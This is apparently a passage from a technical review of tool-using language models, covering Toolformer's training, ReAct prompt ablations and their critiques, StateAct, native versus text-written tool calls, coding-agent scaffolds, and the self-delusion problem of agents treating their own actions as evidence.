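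Schick and colleagues conjecture that the model's own mathematics improved because it had trained on many calls together with their results. This is possible because they used the standard language-modelling objective, which covers every token of the text, including the tool's output. In the example of the 400 participants, the model was trained to predict both the call and the "0.29" after the arrow. In normal use the program supplies that number, but training to predict it gave the model practice at division, with the correct answer to learn from.

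The conjecture is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The researchers dropped every text in which no call survived filtering, and for the calculator they had already selected texts with several numbers in them. The comparison model trained on the unselected collection. Toolformer may therefore have trained on more passages in which numbers follow from each other. Its training also included choosing the operation, and writing "400 / 1400" takes a little mathematical reasoning. Training a second Toolformer with a loss mask over the results would have separated these explanations, but Schick and colleagues don't report doing so.

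Developers now usually apply that mask, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that leaving it out leads to "nonsense gradients". The argument is convincing for reinforcement learning, where the model would receive credit or blame for text it didn't choose. It seems less convincing for Toolformer, which is only trained to predict text, as it was in its original training. Some researchers now exploit the effect. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares training on actions alone with training on actions and observations, and *Tool-to-Self* (2026) gradually replaces real tool results with ones the model simulates, so that the model can eventually do without the tool.

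### Why this is not yet a loop

Toolformer has actions and observations, but it doesn't alternate between them repeatedly as a ReAct agent does. In the tests, Schick and colleagues allowed only one call per input because they worried the model would keep making calls and never produce an answer.

Lifting that limit would not have been enough, because no training example showed the model using the output of one tool as the input of the next. A training text could contain several calls, but the model had written each one without seeing the results of the others. The TempLAMA test asks about facts that change over time, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. The obvious plan is to get the date from the calendar and then ask who Ronaldo plays for on that date, but Toolformer used the calendar in only 0.2% of cases.

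For the same reason, Toolformer cannot refine a search the way a ReAct agent can. It gets one result and has to continue from there, which Schick and colleagues think is partly why it trailed GPT-3 on WebQS.

A deeper difference is that Toolformer's training rewards a call for helping to predict the next five tokens of an existing page, not for helping to complete a task. That works well for looking up a fact, because the fact is usually in those tokens. It would be a strange way to learn to send an email or delete a file, where the point of the action is its effect and the tool may return only "done". The method also has to execute huge numbers of mostly useless calls to find the good ones, which is harmless with a calculator but would be risky with an email account. In the interview with Arize AI, Schick calls Toolformer's approach "passive tool use", meaning that the tools only fetch information,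 and says that tools which change something in the world would call for much more caution.

### What replaced the method

Few developers would now build a tool-using model this way. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) places Toolformer in the second of three overlapping periods, which are prompting, supervised training and reinforcement learning. According to the paper, supervised training made tool calls faster and more reliable than prompting did, but fixed examples were often not enough to teach a model to explore, recover from errors or complete a long task.

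The supervised examples have also changed. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), later training collections synthesize their examples, whereas Toolformer had a model annotate existing text. ToolLLM, for instance, collects thousands of real web services and searches for sequences of calls that solve a task. ToolACE and APIGen invent tools and conversations, and keep only the examples that pass checks of their format, execution and meaning. Toolformer also filtered its examples automatically, but it tested whether a call made a web page more predictable rather than whether the call was correct.

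In 2026, training a model to use tools typically takes several stages. *MidTool* (2026) trains a base model on a large mixture of tool-use data, fine-tunes it on 100,000 selected examples and optionally adds reinforcement learning in 526 synthetic environments. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of variety matter in such environments. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, they generated 458,752 tasks and trained 849 models. As the amount of data grew, adding new tools and new databases for the tools to work on helped more than adding tasks.

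## How much does the prompt format improve results?

Unlike Toolformer, ReAct leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any improvement has to come from the text in the prompt. In 2022, Yao and colleagues measured the improvement by deleting parts of the worked examples and giving each shortened prompt to the same model, PaLM-540B. Deleting the thoughts leaves only actions and observations, a format they call Act. Deleting the actions and observations instead leaves only the thoughts, which is chain-of-thought prompting. Deleting all three leaves questions followed by answers.

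Two of the tests use facts from Wikipedia. Each HotpotQA question requires information from two or more passages, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. In FEVER, the model has to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't contain enough information. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Prompt | What the worked examples contain | HotpotQA | FEVER |
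|:--|:--|--:|--:|
| Standard | Questions and answers only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | Thoughts | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Act | Actions and observations | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | Thoughts, actions and observations | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Chain of thought, most common of 21 answers | Thoughts | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| ReAct, with the 21-answer vote as a fallback | Both kinds of prompt | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The 21-answer vote, with ReAct as a fallback | Both kinds of prompt | 34.2 | 64.6 |

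On HotpotQA, ReAct scored slightly lower than prompts with only questions and answers, so access to Wikipedia did not help this model overall. It did help on FEVER, where a true and a false claim may differ only in a small detail that the model has to look up. Adding thoughts to Act raised the score by about two points on both tests.

The best results came from combining the model's memory with the search. In one version, the program ran ReAct first and switched to the vote if ReAct had not answered within seven steps on HotpotQA or five on FEVER. In the other, it took the vote first and switched to ReAct if fewer than half of the answers agreed. These combinations still scored far below the best systems trained specifically for the two tests, which reached 67.5 on HotpotQA and 89.5 on FEVER. ReAct prompting needed a large model. With the 8- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, it came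 last of the four basic prompts on HotpotQA, though it came first after fine-tuning.

Thoughts helped much more in longer tasks. Yao and colleagues wrote three worked examples for each type of chore in the household game ALFWorld, then made six prompts by using every ordered pair of examples. Over 134 games, the best ReAct prompt succeeded 71% of the time and the best Act prompt 45%. An imitation learner trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of chore reached 37%. ReAct's average across the six prompts was 57%, which is a better guide than the best result to what a newly written prompt would achieve. Even the worst ReAct prompt, at 48%, beat every Act prompt.

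The other long task was WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million products, in which the agent has to buy an item that meets a customer's description. With one worked example, ReAct bought a fully suitable product 40.0% of the time and Act 30.1%. A model trained on about a thousand human shopping sessions succeeded 29.1% of the time, and people succeeded 59.6% of the time.

The content of the thoughts also mattered. Yao and colleagues wrote a version of the ALFWorld prompt in the style of *Inner Monologue*, whose thoughts only restate what the agent can see and what it still has to do. Its best result was 53%. The agent often misjudged when it had finished part of a chore, or didn't know where an object was likely to be.

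None of these comparisons tests the separation of actions and observations. Act has the same separate sections as ReAct, so the gap between the two measures the value of the thoughts. Chain-of-thought prompts have no actions or observations, which is possible only for questions that the model might answer from memory. In ALFWorld, a model without observations could find the lettuce only by luck.

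### What the format costs

To find out why ReAct trailed chain of thought on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from each by hand. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. They also led to 14% of chain of thought's correct answers and 6% of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain of thought's. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. Most of the remaining failures, for both prompts, were correct answers that were not worded as expected.

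Both prompts failed on about 70% of the questions, so these shares are roughly comparable. They suggest that the format stopped the model from making up facts but led it to make more reasoning errors. In one such error, which Yao and colleagues saw often with ReAct but not with chain of thought, the model repeatedly wrote the same thought and action. They suspect that greedy decoding is the cause. The format probably contributes too, because once a context contains the same step twice, a third copy is a likely continuation.

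The deliberately weak search tool explains some of the failed searches, but the model also had trouble recovering from a bad result and rephrasing its search. A model that answers from memory doesn't have this problem, because it receives no observations that could mislead it.

### Changing the thoughts and the examples

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, doubted that the thoughts were responsible for ReAct's success on ALFWorld. They changed the worked examples in the prompt but not the games. In one version, they moved all of an example's thoughts to the beginning, so that the agent would plan once and then only act. In another, they replaced every thought with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step. They also added failed actions to the examples.

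Other versions changed how closely the examples resembled the task. Yao and colleagues had always used two examples of the same type of chore the agent faced. Verma and colleagues either replaced 36 names of objects and places with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", or took one or both examples from a different type of chore.

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), an extended version of the study, added the Act prompt for comparison. These are its success rates on ALFWorld, in percent.

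| Prompt | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Act | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the beginning | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms in the examples | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| One example from another type of chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
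| Both examples from another type of chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The GPT-4 and Claude figures come from only 60 games each, so a rate near 50% could be off by about 13 points either way. Many of the differences in those two columns are uncertain, but GPT-4's drop from 70.0% with Act to 26.7% with ReAct is far too large to be chance. For all three GPT models, putting all the thoughts at the beginning worked better than putting them between actions. For two of those models, meaningless placebo thoughts worked about as well as real ones. Claude, by contrast, did better with ReAct than with Act, and its successes fell by almost half with the placebo.

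In the bottom row, where both examples came from another type of chore, every model almost always failed. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating the example most similar to the task, and that the thoughts contributed little to their performance. As evidence, they report that the action straight after a thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5 Instruct and about 80% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

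Part of the collapse may have occurred because the GPT models hadn't seen the commands they needed. Apart from a one-line instruction, they could learn the game's commands only from the examples. When the task was to put an object somewhere, the replacement examples were about examining an object under a lamp, which doesn't require the "put" command. A person who had never seen the command might fail too. But missing commands can't explain the whole collapse. Claude received extra instructions on how to write actions and still fell to 6.6%. In a separate experiment, the examples covered putting one object in place and the task was to do this with two. The examples contained every command the task required, yet GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9%.

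ReAct seems to have worked on ALFWorld largely because its examples supplied both the commands and a plan that needed only small changes. This makes the result weaker evidence of general planning, and it means someone had to write suitable examples for each new kind of task.

### The case for the thoughts

Bhambri and colleagues found Act slightly ahead of ReAct. The best evidence against this comes from *StateAct*, in which Rozanov and Rei (2024) were developing a new prompt. They ran Act and ReAct on the same 134 games with a slightly older version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Act succeeded 41% of the time and ReAct 64%.

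The model version may explain some of this, but details of the scaffold probably matter too. Rozanov and Rei corrected minor errors in the original ReAct examples. They also noticed that ALFWorld accepted the command "put apple 1 in/on table 1" but rejected it with only "in" or only "on", and they fixed this. One of the failed ReAct runs that Bhambri and colleagues print seems to show the same problem. The agent has a pencil, tries one shelf after another and concludes that it can't put the pencil anywhere in the room. They print only the agent's thoughts, so we don't know how it worded its commands, but a rejected "in" would produce this behaviour.

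GPT-4o scored zero on ALFWorld with every prompt because it wrote justifications before its commands and the program could not parse the output. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to use a more tolerant parser, so that the comparison would be equal across models. This is reasonable, but their results therefore partly measure how well each model's usual output format suits one parser.

The reply only partly supports the claim that the thoughts help. Rozanov and Rei also tested five open models from the Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. On average, ReAct scored 58% to Act's 51% on ALFWorld and 26% to Act's 19% on WebShop, but only 23% to Act's 27% on TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes. The seven-point advantages on ALFWorld and WebShop are much smaller than PaLM's. Since Rozanov and Rei also used examples of the same type of chore as the task, their results don't rebut the finding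 about unfamiliar examples.

### Writing the state into the prompt

Rozanov and Rei's StateAct prompt adds two fixed parts to each step. Before its thought and action, the model restates the goal and then briefly records its situation. In an ALFWorld game about putting a clean tomato in the fridge, this record gives the current location (a countertop), the inventory (nothing) and the places already visited. Rozanov and Rei call the record the state, but it is only the model's account of part of the state. When they compared it with a program that worked out the same facts from the agent's successful actions, the model was right 88% of the time.

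With GPT-3.5, StateAct raised success on ALFWorld from ReAct's 64% to 77%, and with Mixtral-8x22B from 73% to 84%. It also shortened the games, from an average of 31 steps to 19 with GPT-3.5. The savings from shorter games roughly offset the cost of a prompt twice as long, so the total stayed at about $8 for all 134 games.

Across the five open models, the average on ALFWorld rose from 58% to 66%. Most of the gain came from the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, which went from 10% to 46%. The average of the other four rose by only 1.5 points, and the strongest, Qwen2.5-32B, went from 89% to 90%. On the other two tasks, the averages rose from 26% to 28% (WebShop) and from 23% to 31% (TextCraft).

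On ALFWorld, adding only the goal to ReAct raised the open models' average from 58% to 65%, while adding only the state left it at 58%. Repeating the goal probably helps because the original instruction is thousands of tokens back by the end of a long game, and the repetition puts it next to the action it should influence. Adding the state to ReAct helped more on TextCraft, raising the average from 23% to 34%. On WebShop, the best combination included the state but no thoughts.

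### Typed calls and trained calls

People use the name ReAct more loosely now that models learn a format for tool calls in training. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a ReAct agent that uses the model's native function-calling format. In *Turbo Harness* (2026), ReAct means an ordinary tool-calling loop with worked examples and an instruction to write a thought alongside each action. Few studies compare calls written as text with native calls while holding everything else fixed.

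*MCPVerse* (2025) gave models 250 practical tasks, such as finding financial data or editing files, and compared native tool calls with calls written as ordinary text according to instructions in the prompt. The prompt's wording differs from ReAct's, but the principle is the same. In one setting the models had only the tools each task required, and in the other they had more than 220.

| Model | Few tools, native | Few tools, typed | Many tools, native | Many tools, typed |
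|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.3 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5 | 68.1 | 68.3 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 52.1 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | 44.8 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.7 | 28.9 | 18.9 | 20.7 |

With few tools, most models did equally well with typed calls and with calls written in the prompt's format. But Claude 4 Sonnet lost almost half of its successes with the prompt's format, which *MCPVerse* attributes to a mismatch with the call format from the model's training. In more than 70% of cases the model invented something, often the tool's response, although the prompt told it not to. LangChain's stop sequence was meant to prevent the same failure in 2022. With many tools, typed calls were clearly worse for most of the models that *MCPVerse* could test both ways.

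A format can also change the kind of mistake a model makes without changing how often it succeeds. *Live API-Bench* (2025) scored GPT-4o separately on choosing the right functions and on filling in their arguments, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Native calls raised the function score from 0.20 to 0.66 but lowered the argument score from 0.71 to 0.42. The model completed 3% of the tasks either way.

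### Large and small scaffolds

Coding is the clearest test of how much scaffold a recent model needs. A coding agent can do everything with one tool, bash, which runs any command the model writes on the computer. Larger scaffolds add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The smallest scaffold, mini-swe-agent, provides only bash, while Pi and OpenCode provide additional tools. Across the three scaffolds, GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% to 96.6% of the tasks and Kimi K3 solved 96.0% to 97.7%. Inkling solved 89.9% in mini-swe-agent and 91.6% in OpenCode, but only 84.1% in Pi.

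Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a scaffold to help. But GLM-5.3's results varied just as little on the 51 hardest tasks, where it solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold. Over all the runs, the scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in success and the model for 2.7%, about nine times as much even among these three models. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

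Weaker models depend more on the available tools. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a full set of file tools plus bash with bash alone, using the same ReAct loop for both. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 reported software issues to fix, and Terminal-Bench, which has 89 command-line tasks.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, bash only | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, bash only |
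|:--|--:|--:|--:|--:|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

The smallest Nemotron did badly with bash alone because it kept calling tools from its training that this scaffold did not have. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its runs ended after such calls. The largest Nemotron did better without the extra tools, and its cost on SWE-bench Verified fell by about half because it combined several operations in one command. Model size doesn't fully explain these results, since Mistral's model is strong with the full set of tools but scored 23 points lower on SWE-bench Verified without it. About a third of its bash-only runs there ended before it had edited any file. The full set also checks each edited Python file for errors, so the comparison tests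 more than the tools' names and format.

Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a written plan, which works much like StateAct's repeated goal. The model keeps a list of steps, and the program adds the current list to the context at every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, the plan raised the smallest Nemotron's success rate from 13.6% to 25.2%. The largest Nemotron and Mistral's model scored slightly lower with a plan, but their costs fell by about 30%, mainly because they did less checking after an edit.

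The largest effect in the study came from shortening or summarising old text, not from the format of a step. This raised success on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 36 points when the context could hold only 32,000 tokens, because most runs otherwise ran out of space. With 128,000 tokens, the gain was under three points.

Some results point to larger differences between scaffolds. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) cites an 18-point gap on WildClawBench. *SWE-Test* (2026) found that Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max each did better in their own developer's scaffold than in a neutral one. Kimi made more tool calls in the neutral scaffold but solved fewer tasks. Two models are a small sample, but the result would make sense if developers train their models with the scaffolds they sell.

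For a model trained to use tools, the format therefore matters mostly when it differs from the one used in training. A strong model in a familiar format gains little from extra labels, required thoughts or more tools, and a developer can choose between small and large scaffolds mainly on cost. An unfamiliar format is riskier. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 27 points lower with typed calls, even with few tools. That drop is about as large as the lead PaLM's best ReAct prompt had over its best Act prompt on ALFWorld. GPT-5's score did not drop with the same change, so a developer has to test each model to see how much the format matters.

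## Why should a model treat its own actions differently from its observations?

A model should treat its own actions differently mainly to avoid what Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion, which is taking its own action as evidence of a fact it didn't know when it chose the action. Language models are prone to this error because they learn from text by people, who usually know more than they write down. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author have usually looked it up, so in the training texts the name was good evidence of who wrote the paper. Once the guess is in the context, the model may therefore continue as if Maxwell were the author.

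### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and the player tries to find the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of many such games, which include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize, $a$ the box that the player opens and $o$ the result, which is $+1$ for the prize and $-1$ for the frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and the expert's choice always matches it:

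$$P(\theta=1)=P(\theta=2)=\tfrac12,\qquad P(a\mid\theta)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\theta\\ 0 & \text{if } a\ne\theta\end{cases}$$

Now the model plays the game itself, without knowing $\theta$, by sampling the action that it predicts for the expert. It averages over the two possible positions of the prize:

$$P(a=1)=\sum_{\theta}P(a=1\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)=1\cdot\tfrac12+0\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

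So it picks a box at random, which is reasonable. Suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice like any other piece of text, it applies Bayes' rule, as it would to the expert's choice:

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{P(a=1\mid\theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta}P(a=1\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)}=\frac{1\cdot\frac12}{1\cdot\frac12+0\cdot\frac12}=1$$

The model is now certain that the prize is in box 1, and predicts that it will find it:

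$$P(o=+1\mid a=1)=\sum_{\theta}P(o=+1\mid\theta,a=1)\,P(\theta\mid a=1)=1\cdot1+0\cdot0=1$$

It would have reached the same certainty about box 2 if it had happened to pick that one. This is self-delusion.

The mistake is in the factor $P(a=1\mid\theta)$, which describes how the expert chooses. The model's own choice did not depend on $\theta$. Write $\mathrm{do}(a=1)$ for a choice of box 1 that the model made itself, and $Q(a=1)$ for the probability with which it made that choice. This probability is the same wherever the prize is, so it cancels:

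$$P(\theta=1\mid\mathrm{do}(a=1))=\frac{Q(a=1)\cdot\frac12}{Q(a=1)\cdot\frac12+Q(a=1)\cdot\frac12}=\tfrac12$$

$$P(o=+1\mid\mathrm{do}(a=1))=1\cdot\tfrac12+0\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac12$$

The correct forecast is an even chance of the prize.

An intervention blocks only the inference from the action back to its usual causes. The action still has its effects. For example, opening box 1 still determines which box's contents the model sees. Someone therefore has to know what causes what, and the records alone may not show this. Suppose a host waited for the player's choice and then put the prize into that box. The records would look the same as before, with a prize in every opened box, but a forecast of 1 would now be right for the model's own choice too.

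### Locking in on the wrong arm

In the box game, the delusion makes the model's forecast wrong but doesn't change its action, because the model has to pick at random either way. The delusion becomes harmful when later actions depend on that forecast.

Ortega and colleagues show this with a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem that resembles a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. Theirs has five arms. The best arm, $\theta$, pays 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm but is careless, pulling it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model again imitates the expert without knowing $\theta$. After an action and its result, there are two ways to update the probabilities:

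$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid\mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 in the first round, when each arm has a 0.20 chance of being the best. With these payout rates, the probability that arm 3 is the best becomes:

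| Result of the pull | Action treated as evidence | Action treated as an intervention |
|:--|--:|--:|
| Arm 3 pays | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Arm 3 doesn't pay | 0.33 | 0.08 |

If the model treats its own action as evidence, a pull of arm 3 that pays nothing counts in favour of arm 3, when it should count against it. The pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and the missing payment divides them by only 3, so the odds double. Every further pull of arm 3 raises them again, whatever the result.

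Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. Arm 1 was always the best. The digits show which arms the model pulled.

| Treatment of past actions | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|:--|:--|:--|:--|
| As evidence | 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 55222 25241 22222 22225 |
| As interventions | 14431 11531 11411 11111 | 54534 53323 11155 11111 | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

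In the first run in the top row, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds. It got no reward in rounds 3 through 7 but kept pulling that arm. In the second run it also settled quickly on one arm, this time the correct one, and in the third it mostly pulled arm 2. When it treated its actions as interventions, it tried at least four arms in every run and ended up pulling arm 1 nearly all the time. Three runs are very few, but the update factors explain why they turned out this way.

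The method in the bottom row is known as Thompson sampling. In each round, the model behaves as if it had picked an arm at random, according to the current probabilities of each arm being the best, and then acted as the expert would if that arm were the best. It explores while the probabilities are spread out and explores less as results come in.

### When the problem fades

If the observations reveal the hidden fact, the model reaches the same answer whether or not it treats its actions as observations. With a note on the boxes giving the prize's location, the model would assign probability 1 to one box before acting, and its own choice could not change that. An observation after the action can also correct the delusion, as when a model opens the fridge and finds no lettuce.

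In the bandit problem, no single observation shows that the agent chose the wrong arm, because even the best arm often gives no reward. Self-delusion should therefore matter most for agents whose feedback is vague, late or missing. A coding agent that can run the tests after each change is much less vulnerable to it than an agent that writes a long report and never learns whether its assumptions were true.

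Feedback doesn't always help a learner, even when it eventually reveals the hidden fact. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied tasks in which the learner finds out more about that fact as the attempt goes on. Learners trained only on the expert's records treated their own poor early actions as the expert's, and often repeated them. Learners trained on situations they had produced themselves learned to recover. In several simulated control tasks, the learners trained only on the expert's records performed worse with access to the history than without it, presumably because the history contained their own actions.

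### Why more demonstrations don't help

More expert records don't fix self-delusion, because what the model learned from them is true. Whenever the expert opened box 1, the prize was in it, and more games would only confirm this. The records lack games in which someone without the expert's knowledge chose a box, and if the expert is perfect, they include no game in which the player found a frog.

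Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that needs the expert to be present. In each training game, only the expert knows $\theta$. The model chooses an action, and the game continues from that action even if it was a bad one. The expert then names the action they would have taken, and training raises the model's probability for it. This is called counterfactual teaching because the expert's action never takes place. For observations, the method uses factual teaching, in which the model predicts what the environment will return and learns from the actual result. In the box game, the model would find a frog half the time and learn to assign the prize a probability of ½.

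Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained in this way learns the action probabilities

$$P(a_t\mid a_{<t},o_{<t})=Q(a_t\mid\mathrm{do}(a_{<t}),o_{<t}),$$

where $a_{<t}$ and $o_{<t}$ are all earlier actions and observations, and $Q$ is now the distribution that the expert and the tasks define. The model's past actions count as interventions and its past observations as evidence.

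Recorded games can't replace the expert here. Suppose the model trains on a record in which the expert pulled arm 2, but the model pulls arm 4. The record doesn't show what reward arm 4 would have given. The trainer could switch to a record that begins with arm 4, but that expert may have pulled it because it was the best arm in that game. Even a dataset with every possible sequence of pulls would have this problem. Ortega and colleagues concluded that training from records alone requires added assumptions about what the expert knew, and left open how to include them.

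An expert who is present can't pass on everything either. In on-policy self-distillation, one model plays both the student and the teacher. The student attempts a problem, and the teacher, which also has a reference solution in its context, supplies the target probabilities for each next token. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that when a model with 1.7 billion parameters started from partial attempts that had failed, it reached a correct answer 77% of the time as the teacher and 37% as the student. But the student can't see the solution, so the best it can learn is the average of what the teacher would do across all the solutions that fit the text so far. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of the method, concludes that the hidden information is riskier the more it reveals the answer.

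*PAST* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the student learns nothing. The task is to write a string of all 0s or all 1s. The teacher is given a hidden random digit and recommends it at every position, so its own strings are always correct. The student can't predict that digit from what it has written so far, so on average the teacher's advice is an even chance of 0 or 1. The student was already choosing that way, and its success rate for ten digits stays at about 0.2%.

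Copying the teacher's finished strings would work perfectly in this task. The student would choose its first digit at random and then repeat it. A model benefits from following its own earlier actions when a task only requires consistency, because there is no hidden fact for it to get wrong.

### Expecting to play badly

Self-delusion is a mistake about the environment. Douglas and colleagues describe a related mistake about the model's own future actions, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. It can occur when developers train a model on players of mixed ability and then prompt it for a winner's actions, for instance by starting the text with a "win" marker.

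In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best plan. A game that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and any other game loses.

Suppose the records come from players who chose every card at random. After a first diamond, such a player wins only if the next two cards are also diamonds, which has a probability of ¼. After a first heart, the probability is ½. Among the winners, the share who began with a diamond ($\diamondsuit$) is therefore

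$$P(\diamondsuit\mid\text{win})=\frac{\frac14\cdot\frac12}{\frac14\cdot\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac12}=\tfrac13$$

A model that imitates winners starts with a diamond only a third of the time, less often than the random players did, because most players in its data who started with a diamond didn't play the two more they needed to win. Yet a diamond is the model's best opening. It would win every time after one, because it would play two more diamonds, as all the winners who started with a diamond did.

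The remedy is to let the model play, then train it on the games it wins. Douglas and colleagues give only the 1/3 figure, and the later rows of the table come from applying their retraining rule again.

| Player | Probability of a diamond first | Chance of winning |
|:--|--:|--:|
| Random players in the records | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model that imitates their wins | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After retraining once on its own wins | 1/2 | 3/4 |
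| After retraining twice | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After retraining three times | 4/5 | 9/10 |

The model always wins after a diamond and wins half the time after a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to an optimal policy in any finite game where the model sees the full state and initially gives every action some probability. The last condition matters in practice because a model can't learn from a winning move it never tries.

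### A padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested both failures with small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. For self-delusion, they used a simulated padlock with 15 switches, which opens when all are in the right position. Ten of the positions are the same in every game and five change. The experts in the training data know the full code, so a model can learn the ten fixed positions but not the other five. It can also learn that the lock opens after an expert sets the last switches, and it then predicts that the lock will open even when it has only guessed their positions.

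The delusion measure compares the model's forecast that the lock will open with the true probabilities, and is zero if they agree. After training on the experts, it was 1.3863, the score for being certain of an event whose true probability is one quarter. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on its own attempts, with the failed ones marked as failures, and the measure fell to 0.1773.

Accuracy rose only slightly, from 16.3% to 17.1%. A player who sets the ten known switches and then flips each of the others at most once tries at most 6 of the 32 combinations, or 18.75%. Both versions were close to that limit, and to do much better the model would have needed to flip some switches again. Fine-tuning corrected the forecast, but there is little sign that the model used it to search for longer. The expert records still helped, because a model trained only on random moves opened the lock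 just 0.05% of the time.

Fine-tuning a model on its own attempts helped because the attempts included the real results. But Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text joins the next training corpus with nothing to show whether it was true, training on it confirms the model's delusions.

To test predictor-policy incoherence, Douglas and colleagues trained a model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and had it play as a winner against a random opponent. A win scored 1 and a draw ½. After two rounds of fine-tuning on its own games, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first and from 0.62 to 0.68 when it went second, although it had gone first in all the fine-tuning games. But the first player's measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 after the first round, then rose to 4.63 after the second. This rise doesn't contradict the theory, which guarantees zero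 incoherence only in the limit, but it leaves the reason for the better scores uncertain.

### Tests in large language models

Few researchers have tested either failure directly in large language models, and Douglas and colleagues left such tests to future work. The closest studies, from 2025, measure how models respond to their own past actions, but none trains a model on data from an informed expert and then compares its forecasts with $P(o\mid a)$ and $P(o\mid\mathrm{do}(a))$.

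*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a history of pulls from a ten-armed bandit. A random policy had chosen the arms, and the researchers then repeated the last pull up to 100 times, so the number of pulls was no evidence of an arm's quality. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, still chose the most frequent arm 96% of the time, even if that arm gave low rewards. The model with 27 billion parameters did so only 14% of the time.

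The larger model had another weakness. It settled early on the best of the few arms it had tried. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models trained on bandits. In any given game, these models chose the best arm either almost always or very rarely. This looks like the lock-in that Ortega and colleagues describe, but lock-in alone doesn't prove self-delusion, because a player who correctly treats every action as an intervention can also stop exploring too soon.

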